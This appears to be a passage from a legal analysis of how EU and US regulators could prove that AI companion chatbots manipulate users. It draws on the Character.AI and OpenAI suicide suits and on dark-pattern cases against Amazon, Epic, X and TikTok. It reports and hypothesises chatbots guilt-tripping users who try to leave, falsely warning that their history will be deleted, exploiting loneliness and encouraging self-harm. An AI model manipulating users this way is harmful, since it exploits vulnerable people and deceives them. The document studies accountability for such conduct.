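The manipulation ban requires significant harm, unlike consumer law, but the Act does not define "significant harm". Physical, psychological and financial harm all count. In paragraphs 91 to 93 of its guidelines, the Commission tells regulators to consider the harm's severity, context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. A system that encourages self-harm or serious crime should reach the threshold, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below it.

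Cumulative harm matters most for companion apps. Losing an hour of sleep once is trivial, but losing an hour five nights a week adds up to 260 hours in a year. The Commission accepts that short-term, reversible effects can become significant if they occur frequently, and that harms can compound each other, as when addictive use leads to anxiety and then insomnia. The regulator should therefore present evidence of how the app affected the woman over the whole year, rather than on her worst evening.

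Small losses spread across many people are harder to classify as significant harm. If a false warning leads a million users to spend €10 each, the company gains €10 million, but no user loses much. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to significance, but also says in paragraph 91 that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that wording, a regulator cannot establish significant harm just by adding up trivial losses. Consumer law is better suited to such a case.

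The threshold is lower for vulnerable people, particularly children. If a chatbot exploits a user's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, a separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) applies. A breach of that ban is slightly easier to prove, because regulators don't have to show that the user's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Loneliness does not count as one of these vulnerabilities, since anyone can be lonely, but the Commission accepts in paragraph 109 that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

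Neither the Act nor the Commission attaches a percentage to "reasonably likely" harm. Suppose a guilt-tripping app has two million users, and one in 10,000 becomes so dependent that they need treatment. Any single user is very unlikely to need treatment, but about 200 people probably will. The Commission's examples favour judging likelihood across all users. In paragraph 84, a well-being chatbot falls under the ban if it exploits people's vulnerabilities to push them into dangerous exercise, and it is reasonable to expect that "certain users" will follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack.

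The harm must also follow from the distorted behaviour. If heavy users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, the apps may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have chosen the apps. Even if the apps cause loneliness, the cause might be the hours people spend with a friendly chatbot and not the guilt trips. The comparison used to measure a change in decisions can therefore help test for harm too. If the guilt trips are harmful, users who get them should sleep less, or see their friends less, than users of the same app who don't.

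Most companies will argue that the harm had other causes, relying on the exclusion in paragraph 96 for outside factors that a provider could not foresee. The Commission's example is a person who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that are unknown to the provider and unrelated to the system.

That example is less helpful to companion apps than to most software, because users tell their companions about their private lives. Suppose the woman's husband died in March and the app stored this in its memory. Although no employee read the note, the company could easily foresee that some users would be grieving, because it built a product that invites such confidences and uses them to shape its replies. The regulator would argue that guilt-tripping a depressed person is reasonably likely to make the depression worse, without claiming that the company caused her grief or depression.

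The Commission adds in paragraph 94 that the opacity or transparency of a system may affect the conclusion about causation, but does not say which side this favours. The adverse inference that Gervais and Nay propose would favour the regulator.

### How the suits over deaths argue causation

American families have been trying to prove the hardest version of this chain, in which the harm is a death. In their suits, they have to show that the product contributed to what happened to one person, while a regulator enforcing the AI Act can rely on harm that is reasonably likely across many users.

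In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her complaint connected the death to the chatbot partly by timing, stating that Setzer took his life moments after telling a character that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). It also relied on the chatbot's cumulative effect. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers acted for Garcia, describes the death as the predictable result of months of manipulation.

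The argument that a chatbot's influence built up over months is stronger than the argument from timing, though it takes more evidence. A teenager who spends hours a day in an app is likely to have used it shortly before almost anything he does, so timing alone proves little. The content of the last messages makes the timing stronger evidence. Months of conversation could show whether his plans changed as the chatbot's replies changed, and whether he had started to withdraw from other people before he began using it.

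In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. According to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025), the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability survived, but she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her as writing that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" and that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm.

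Those sentences come from a stage at which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so they are not findings on causation. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties later settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so no jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

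Most of the attention has since moved to OpenAI, which faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these to earlier claims against Meta. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* treats it as an open question whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

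OpenAI contested causation in an earlier suit, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. In its November 2025 answer, the company argued that Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

His earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that he would have been at some risk without ChatGPT, but they do not show that the risk would have been just as high. Repeated referrals to help are evidence of precautions, but their value depends on what else the chatbot wrote in the same conversations. The argument about misuse draws on an old rule in American law, under which suicide often counted as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain. Courts have made exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to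 prevent the suicide, and these vary from state to state.

An existing illness makes causation even harder to prove. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. A defendant could argue that the illness would have led to the attempt anyway. American courts generally hold defendants fully liable for harm they cause, even when the victim was unusually fragile, but the plaintiff must still show that the chatbot made a difference. Under the AI Act, his illness would count towards the significance of the harm, and a regulator would ask what ChatGPT tends to do when users show signs of mania.

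Foreseeability is also in dispute when the victim is not the user. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The EU ban also covers harm to people other than the user. If a regulator first proved that OpenAI used a prohibited technique, it would then have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the technique would push some users towards violence, but not that OpenAI knew of this man's plan.

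## What dark-pattern cases have proved, and with what evidence

A regulator trying to prove that a chatbot distorted people's decisions can learn from cases about dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer, deceive or obstruct users so that they make choices they otherwise wouldn't. Authorities have pursued such cases for years and know which kinds of evidence hold up. Some of that evidence has no obvious equivalent when the manipulative message is a reply the chatbot generated once, for one person.

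### How the FTC built its case against Amazon

The largest case concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership, which cost American customers $14.99 a month and renewed until they cancelled. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent and then obstructing them when they tried to cancel. The agency relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. ROSCA requires online sellers of subscriptions that renew automatically to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

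The FTC started with the pages that shoppers saw. At the checkout, a large orange button with wording such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in Amazon Prime, while the link to decline was much less noticeable. Joining took one or two clicks, whereas the cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad", took at least six on a computer, over four pages with fifteen options. The button marked "End Membership" only led to more pages.

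The agency then used Amazon's own files to show what the company knew. According to one memo, "customers sign up without knowing they did". When Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled, some said they did so because they had never meant to join, though the public version of the complaint leaves out how many.

Amazon had also run A/B tests of clearer designs. In 2018 a team tried new sign-up pages on a small share of American customers. It replaced the offer of free shipping on the button with "Start your 30-day FREE trial", changed the link for declining to "No Thanks", and made the price and automatic renewal easier to see. According to the FTC, subscriptions fell and the Prime division dropped the project. In 2019 a senior executive allowed improvements only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced similar changes in September 2020, subscriptions fell again, and that December two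 executives decided to permanently return to the old design.

These tests come close to measuring distortion directly, because they compare the same shop with and without the unclear design. They probably overstate it, since some of the lost customers may have joined knowingly for the free shipping. Amazon's marketing expert, Donna Hoffman, also argued that the tests had methodological limitations, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Expert Testimony on Legitimate Marketing Practices Admitted*. The tests are stronger evidence of knowledge, because the executives saw that clearer pages reduced subscriptions and went back to the unclear ones.

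Future investigators may not find employees writing so openly. When a program manager raised the problem in a group email, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Lawyers at other companies have presumably read the complaint and advised employees not to discuss such problems over email.

### What the judge decided and what he left to a jury

Before trial, both sides asked Judge John Chun for summary judgment, which an American judge grants only when no reasonable jury could decide the point the other way. His *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025), issued on 17 September, decided one of the three ROSCA claims in the FTC's favour and left the rest for trial.

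| Question | FTC's evidence | Amazon's evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did customers see the terms before giving billing details? | Screenshots showing the order of the pages | Expert testimony that the terms appeared in several places | FTC won |
| Were the terms clear and noticeable? | Screenshots, including one page that called Prime "FREE" four times | Consumer research and a design expert | Jury |
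| Did customers give informed consent? | Screenshots and a survey | The buttons' wording, and evidence that shoppers understand such buttons | Jury |
| Was cancelling simple? | Three separate confirmations; many members who failed to cancel used no benefits for the next 90 days | Research showing that people could find and complete the process; four other ways to cancel | Jury |

The claim the FTC won against Amazon did not require proof of manipulation. Amazon had asked for payment details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next, which was true regardless of what anyone believed or intended. The FTC also had years of memos, tests and surveys as evidence that Amazon had misled people, but this was only enough to send that question to a jury, not to win without a trial.

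The 90-day figure is clever evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or admissions. People who decide to keep a membership usually use it, so non-use suggests that a member wrongly believed they had cancelled. The figure can still be challenged, because plenty of people knowingly pay for things they never use.

The judge also held that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable if Amazon had broken the law. The FTC did not have to show that they meant to deceive anyone. They had authority over the sign-up and cancellation pages and repeatedly received reports about customers' problems, and no other evidence supported their later testimony that they had not intended to break the law. The judge left the liability of a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, to the jury, partly because Prime did not report directly to him until 2021. The jury would also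 have decided whether Amazon knew enough about its violations to owe civil penalties.

According to *Amazon loses 'dark patterns' expert in approaching trial against US FTC* (Swift, 2025), Judge Chun excluded Amazon's witness on dark patterns because his opinions on design lacked a methodological basis. The judge let another Amazon expert testify about a consumer survey, finding his methods reliable and widely accepted. A regulator that calls a psychologist to say that a chatbot's replies "feel manipulative" should expect the objection that this opinion also lacks a methodological basis.

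The most useful ruling for chatbot cases concerned how to count victims. The FTC's economist, Neale Mahoney, estimated how many people had joined Prime by accident. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert's Testimony on Prime Enrollments and Cancellations Admitted* (2025), Amazon replied that only 49 of 2.7 million customers scored above 50 in his predictions, so only those 49 had probably been harmed. Judge Chun rejected this argument and ruled that a jury could hear the estimate, but did not decide whether it was right. If 100,000 customers each have a 10% chance of having joined by accident, about 10,000 of them did, even though any given customer probably did not. The same reasoning would support a group figure for the guilt trip.

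Amazon had also complained that Mahoney ignored the benefits members got from Prime. The judge accepted his approach because the alleged deception concerned how people joined and left, not the value of the service. Companion apps will certainly argue that their users enjoy the companionship, and regulators can give the same answer.

The trial began on 22 September 2025 and ended in a settlement on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would compensate an estimated 35 million consumers. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and can no longer make customers click on a statement that they do not want free shipping. That wording resembles a mild guilt trip because it makes people describe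 a sensible refusal as foolish.

Amazon paid $2.5 billion to settle but neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as Willkie's *FTC reaches historic $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon* (2025) notes, and it maintained that it and its executives had always followed the law. The largest dark-pattern case to date therefore established that Amazon collected billing details too early, but the claim that it tricked its customers remained an allegation.

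### Fortnite's buttons and timers

Three years earlier, the FTC had settled with Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite. The agency alleged that confusing buttons made players buy costumes and other virtual items by accident, sometimes while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic let children spend money on a parent's saved card without asking the parent, and locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card company.

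The FTC reported that Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Employees had suggested a confirmation screen, but Epic rejected the idea, partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases". The most damaging evidence concerned refunds. An employee who helped design the refund option said he had put the link somewhere obscure, and reported that no player had found it in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior told him that "it is perfect where it is at". Together, the two employees' statements suggest more strongly than either would alone that Epic knew the design hid the option and wanted to keep it that way.

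Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and to stop using dark patterns to charge people. The $520 million reported in most headlines includes a separate $275 million penalty for violating children's privacy rules, according to the FTC. Epic said that long-standing industry practices were no longer enough because regulators were applying old laws in new ways. Because the case settled, no court tested either side's evidence.

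The Dutch consumer authority then fined Epic €1,125,000 over the same game in May 2024, under the national rules that implement the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It objected to phrases such as "Buy now" in Fortnite's shop, and to countdown timers combined with constantly changing stock that pressured children to buy quickly. Epic disputed the decision.

The directive also has an outright ban on directly urging children to buy something, so the authority had to prove only what the shop told players and that it was addressing children. A companion chatbot that tells a twelve-year-old to buy the premium plan so that it can remember her could fall under the same ban, regardless of how the model learned to write that.

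### X's checkmark and the addictive feeds

The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) also depended on a false impression that investigators could check. Article 25 of the DSA bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It prohibits much of the same conduct as the AI Act's manipulation ban but does not require purpose or significant harm.

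On Twitter, a blue checkmark meant that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. After Twitter became X, anyone could pay for the checkmark and the label "verified", and X did not meaningfully check their identity. The European Commission held in its *Commission Decision* of 5 December 2025 that this design deceived users. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission linked the checkmark to a greater risk of scams and impersonation. Of the €120 million fine, €45 million was for the checkmark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data, which are unrelated to manipulation.

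Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision by subpoena and released it in January 2026, calling the fine a punishment for defending free speech. Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026) reports that they drew attention to one of the Commission's examples, a parody Donald Duck account that had received a checkmark. The example proves that X did not check identities. It is weaker evidence that the checkmark deceived anyone, because nobody would believe the account belonged to Donald Duck. Accounts that impersonate real people and companies are better evidence of deception.

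As with the checkmark, an investigator can check the false warning in the goodbye case by comparing what the product told users with how it works. However, Article 25 would rarely help, because it applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public and normally doesn't cover private conversations with a companion chatbot.

The Commission has since turned to designs that do not mislead users about facts. In February 2026 it announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that endless new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". In its announcement, the Commission also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and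 entirely meritless".

In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026) puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

Preliminary findings are accusations, and the company may reply before any final decision. These findings also rest on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so the Commission can fault TikTok for not examining night-time use without proving that a design trick cost any particular teenager sleep. A regulator cannot prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a) this way. Still, companion apps also hold figures on night-time use, and a company that ignores them will find it harder to argue that dependence was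 unforeseeable.

### What happens when researchers test dark patterns

Enforcement evidence always comes from companies that had reasons to choose their designs. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz instead assigned designs to participants at random. They surveyed nearly 2,000 American adults about privacy, then offered them a data protection plan that was free at first and charged a monthly fee later. The participants believed the offer was real.

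One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button was marked "recommended", the alternative was "other options" instead of a plain no, and people who kept declining had to choose a statement such as one saying they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which added pages about identity theft that people could not skip immediately and a confusingly worded final question.

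| Design | Accepted the plan | Difference from the plain offer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

More than half of those who accepted under the mild design (14.5 of every 25.8) would therefore have declined a plain offer. Charging more for the plan did not noticeably change how many people took it. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild patterns than well-educated ones.

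The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not. Regulators often learn about a practice from complaints, and a company that doubles its sales with mild pressure may receive few more complaints than an honest competitor.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the patterns separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Loaded language worked moderately well, and "act now" messages did not increase sales. For the goodbye case, these results somewhat support the claim that guilt changes decisions, and give rather less support to the claim that urgency does. But the participants had no relationship with the company that made the offer, so the experiments cannot show how much stronger the effect is when a companion of eight months tells her that it thought she cared than when a button makes someone feel slightly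 foolish.

### From a fixed page to a reply generated once

Screenshots were enough to win part of the Amazon case because millions of people saw much the same pages. A screenshot of the goodnight message proves only that the chatbot sent it to one woman on one night. The company could say the message was highly unusual, and nobody could check that by going back to the same page.

Judge Chun noted that Amazon had personalised one of its main sign-up pages using the customer's past behaviour, eligibility for Prime and shopping basket, so the contrast with chatbots is slightly less sharp than it first appears. The FTC could handle this variation because the page had a limited number of versions, all built from the same parts. A chatbot has no list of versions, but investigators can still measure how often it gives a certain kind of reply in a certain situation. If it uses guilt in 320 of every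 1,000 farewells, that rate is the closest equivalent to Amazon's sign-up page as evidence. Establishing the rate takes much more work than documenting a page, and the company can dispute both the choice of farewells and the definition of guilt.

A companion app also has ordinary screens, such as the payment page, the notifications, the cancellation process and the button for deleting an account. Someone designed these, and they are the same for many users. If the payment page repeats the false claim that the app will delete the woman's history, a regulator can use a screenshot to prove that the claim appeared there, and examine the conversation later.

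Internal messages are harder to replace as evidence. Amazon's staff argued for years about the words on one button, so their emails recorded why they kept each version. Nobody at the companion company discussed the wording of the goodnight message before the woman read it, so staff messages there are more likely to show that the company tolerated a pattern of such messages than that it chose the wording of this one.

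Companies that run chatbots do many A/B tests, but these often compare two whole models. Suppose a new model cuts the rate of guilt-tripping at bedtime from 32% to 2%, and the average evening session falls from 50 minutes to 43. The drop could come from less guilt-tripping, but it could also come from the new model being less funny or slower to reply. Amazon changed only a few words. Investigators should first look for tests in which the chatbot company changed only one line of the system prompt, because these would be nearly as informative as Amazon's.

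Complaint and usage data may even mislead a regulator. Players noticed when Fortnite charged them for a costume they didn't want, and people who thought they had left Prime stopped using it. But someone who stays with a companion chatbot out of guilt keeps using it, so she looks like a satisfied customer in the data. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) says that users reported grief when Replika, a popular companion app, restricted its romantic features in February 2023. Strongly attached users may complain the most when a company makes its chatbot less engaging, so a regulator that counted complaints could conclude that the safer version was the harmful one.

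Surveys are most useful in chatbot cases where the technique produces a false belief, such as the one about the woman's history. They are less useful where it produces guilt, because a user who says the chatbot made her feel bad for leaving may have felt bad anyway, and she may describe the same feeling as affection.

### Lauren Willis on selling by machine

The law professor Lauren Willis described much of this problem in *Deception by Design* (2020), before chatbots could sell much. She focused on software that tests many versions of a sales page and shows each visitor the one most likely to make them buy.

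Regulators have traditionally proved deception by reading an advertisement, showing it to a panel of consumers, or finding evidence that the company meant to mislead. These methods all assume a stable advertisement that somebody composed. If each customer sees a different page that soon disappears, the regulator cannot read what the victim read or show it to a panel. The typical consumer a judge has in mind may never have been shown the page, because the software chose it for people who are easier to confuse. The deception can also happen without anyone intending it, because software optimized for sales will select confusing designs if they sell more.

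Willis would therefore judge marketing messages by their effect on customers. Under a duty she calls fair marketing by design, companies would have to set up their systems so that customers understand what they are buying, and test real customers to show that they do. An auditor of the companion app might ask a random sample of new subscribers what would have happened to their history without the plan. If 45% wrongly answered that the app would have deleted it, that result would count against the company, whatever the chatbot had said to each of them.

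This would work well for the false warning, without the auditor having to read any private conversations. It would do little about the guilt trip, which does not mislead the woman about the facts. Willis was writing about deception, but much of what people object to in companion chatbots is pressure.

Customers also misunderstand products for reasons the seller did not cause. If 20% of people who subscribed through a plain web page hold the same false belief about their history, the chatbot can have caused only part of the 45%. A fair rule would need either a comparison group or a tolerated level of error, and companies and regulators would fight over both. Companies could also game the test, for example by emailing customers the right answer the day before the auditor calls. Small companies would find regular audits expensive, though a shared template for common products could reduce the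 cost.

A more basic objection is that the duty makes companies prove their innocence. That is easier to defend as a condition of doing business, like a car safety test, than as grounds for a fine of 7% of turnover.

The Amazon case also suggests that Willis was slightly too pessimistic about existing methods. A company that optimises its sales by experiment has to record which version sold more, and a regulator can use those records to show how much the confusion increased sales. The records can show a pattern across millions of customers, even though they cannot recover the page that one customer saw. Her argument is stronger for chatbots, because a model can learn a tactic during training without anyone identifying it in an experiment.

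### Action against companion chatbots

Regulators have already acted against companion apps, and so far they have proved failures in data protection and age checks. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected, among other things, that the sign-up process asked for a name, an email address and a gender but did not verify age. The app did not block users even when they said they were minors, which anyone with a phone could confirm in a few minutes.

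Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in the spring of 2025. Mills lists the grounds as inadequate age verification, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data, and a lack of transparency about how the company used it. The authority did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone, although articles about manipulative chatbots often mention the fine. It did not need to prove manipulation, because data protection law required Luka to justify its use of personal data whether or not the app did any harm. The authority also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika, which is more relevant to how a chatbot becomes manipulative.

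Manipulation is central to a 67-page complaint about Replika that three organisations filed with the FTC in January 2025. According to Mills, they alleged faked testimonials, manipulative tactics for selling upgrades, and design choices that took advantage of vulnerable users. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC does not have to act on it, so these allegations are leads rather than findings. Some would be much easier to investigate than others. To prove that a testimonial is fake, the FTC would need only to look for the customer, but proving that an upgrade offer exploited a user's loneliness would require evidence of what data the app had about her, when the offer appeared and what other users saw.

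In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The orders were for a market study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

American states have investigated and sued chatbot developers, but none of these actions appears to have produced a court finding of manipulation by early December 2026. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI deceptively offered mental health services to children. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026, with allegations that included psychological manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. Character.AI's settlements with bereaved families also did not determine whether manipulation had occurred.

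State consumer protection laws give these prosecutors another option. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers, a state can compare the advertisement with the company's test results and with the chatbot's replies to a simulated fourteen-year-old. The deceptive statement is then the advertisement, which the company wrote, approved and showed to everyone, so the state can prove its contents much as the FTC proved the order of Amazon's checkout pages. The state could win such a case without a court deciding whether the chatbot manipulated the teenagers who used it.

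## Burden of proof and the power to obtain evidence

The AI Act sets a maximum fine for manipulation but no standard of proof. Courts will have to settle how convincing the evidence must be, and EU judges will probably borrow from competition law, under which the European Commission has fined companies for more than fifty years. The regulator also has to obtain the evidence, most of which is on the company's servers.

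### Who has to convince the court

The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays uncertain, and the standard of proof determines how sure the court must be. The European Union's *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a paper for the OECD, divides the burden in two. The legal burden stays throughout with the authority that alleges the infringement. The evidentiary burden, the job of producing the next piece of evidence, can pass back and forth. If a regulator in the goodbye case produces two hundred transcripts containing the false warning about lost conversations, the company will probably lose the point unless it has an answer. The regulator still loses if the court ends up unsure.

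EU courts avoid expressing the standard of proof as a percentage, but for competition infringements they generally require a "firm conviction". For mergers, where the Commission has to predict the future under tight deadlines, they ask only whether harm to competition is more likely than not. A manipulation case concerns past conduct and can end in a very large fine, so the stricter standard seems more likely to apply. A causal chain that is only about 51% likely to hold would narrowly meet the merger standard but would leave few judges firmly convinced.

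Companies also benefit from the presumption of innocence. In *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied it to competition cases that can end in fines, and held that any doubt the judges still have must favour the company. The Court called the presumption a general principle of EU law, so a company facing a fine of 7% of turnover under the AI Act should presumably have at least as much protection as one accused of joining a cartel.

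Before the AI Office can decide that a company has committed a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can reply and can see the AI Office's file, except for internal documents and letters between authorities. The two sides negotiate the terms of access, and the AI Office sets them if they can't agree. Under Article 75c(6), the EU Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and daily penalties, so the judges can lower or raise the amount the AI Office set, which makes an appeal slightly risky.

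If a national authority fined the Lisbon start-up, the appeal would go to a national court. EU competition law leaves the standard of proof in such cases to national law, within general EU principles. The AI Act does not harmonise it either, so the same evidence could be enough in one member state but not in another.

### The broken seal in Munich

In *E.ON Energie*, competition inspectors left documents overnight in a locked room at the energy company's Munich office in May 2006 and stuck a plastic seal across the door. By morning the word "VOID" was visible all over the seal, as happens when someone peels it off. The company pointed out that the seal was past its shelf life. It also produced statements from 20 keyholders who denied opening the door, and three expert reports on how such seals react to stress, cleaning fluid and humidity. The Commission hired its own adhesives expert and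 fined the company €38 million.

According to the Court, if the Commission infers an infringement only because nothing else seems to explain the facts, the company can defeat the case with another plausible explanation. But if the Commission has evidence that is sufficient in principle, such as the inspectors' report on the seal, the company can't just raise a possibility. In this case, the company had to prove both that something was wrong with the seal and that this could account for the marks.

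A regulator investigating a chatbot wants evidence specific enough that the company can't answer it with a general explanation. Suppose the regulator knows only that evening sessions grew by a quarter after the company switched models, and infers that the new model manipulates people. The company can reply that the new model is funnier, and the case probably ends there. If the regulator instead has transcripts, the app's storage settings and a test in which a false warning appears mainly when users try to leave, the company would have to show that hallucination explains this pattern, not just that chatbots sometimes hallucinate.

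### How a "plausible" link fits a strict standard

In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for a "plausible" causal link from technique to distortion to harm. This conflicts less than it seems to with a court's wish to be firmly convinced, because a plausible link is what the regulator has to prove, while firm conviction is how well it has to prove it. A product inspector can be quite certain that a heater is likely to start fires before it has started any. Similarly, a court could be firmly convinced that a chatbot's guilt trips are reasonably likely to cause serious harm. Judges themselves blur this distinction. According to the European Union's paper, one competition judgment described the relevant effects as "capable" of occurring, "likely" and "probable" in different paragraphs.

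This has limits, because "plausible" is weaker than "reasonably likely", although the Commission writes the two with a slash between them in paragraphs 76 and 84, as if they meant the same. It is plausible that a particular user bought the paid plan because her sister recommended it, but it may not be likely. Under *E.ON Energie*, a plausible explanation from the company can defeat an inference, so a regulator with only a plausible explanation of its own should expect to lose. Article 5 requires that the technique cause the decision and that harm be at least reasonably likely, and the Court will probably hold regulators to that wording.

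### Expert evidence in American courts

Much of the evidence on distortion will come from psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists. EU judges assess evidence freely. They generally let both sides submit expert reports and then decide how much weight each deserves.

American federal judges first decide whether an expert may testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have asked whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. State courts, which are hearing many of the suits over chatbot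 deaths, apply their own versions of these rules.

Amazon's witness on dark patterns failed this kind of test. A psychologist who had read fifty chats and judged them manipulative would probably fail it too. She would have a much better chance if she had given three colleagues written criteria, had each of them label the same thousand replies separately, and could report how often they disagreed. If the court admitted her testimony, the FTC would still have to prove its civil case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than firm conviction.

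### What the AI Office can demand

The European Union's Digital Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers over chatbots in Articles 75a to 75d. If ChatGPT had sent the goodnight message, a complaint would be enough for the AI Office to ask questions, even before opening a formal investigation. It could send a simple request, which OpenAI could ignore but not answer misleadingly, or a formal decision, which OpenAI would have to obey.

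A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for disobeying a decision, but only up to €7.5 million or 1% for a false or incomplete answer. On paper, a company with damaging evidence in its files therefore risks a larger fine by refusing to reply than by replying dishonestly.

An early order to retain data may be the most valuable step, because companies delete conversations and retire old model versions. The order can cover all data and documents that the AI Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Article 75a(2) expressly lets the AI Office use its ordinary powers before opening an investigation, but the retention power comes from a later paragraph with no rule on timing. A company might therefore contest a retention order issued before an investigation opens.

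The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. The older powers in Article 74 to see training data and source code cover only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes recruitment software but usually not companion chatbots. The new power is not limited to high-risk systems, but it is vague. OpenAI could argue that "access" means an account with generous usage limits, while the AI Office would want the system prompt, the memory and earlier versions of the model. The AI Office can also buy the product under a cover identity and see how it behaves, as product inspectors have long done.

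During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so an inspection is less useful against a company that trains its models in California. For records kept there, the AI Office depends on remote inspections, formal orders and the threat of daily penalties.

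Those penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. They can enforce information requests, inspections, commitments and final decisions. The list does not mention orders for access, explanations or data retention. To enforce those orders, the AI Office may have to rely on an ordinary fine, or argue that a company that ignores them is refusing to submit to an investigation.

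The AI Office has a small staff and will need help. It can appoint outside experts and auditors, borrow investigators from willing national authorities, and bill a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation. It can also close a case by making the company's commitments binding, but it must reject commitments that would not ensure compliance. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

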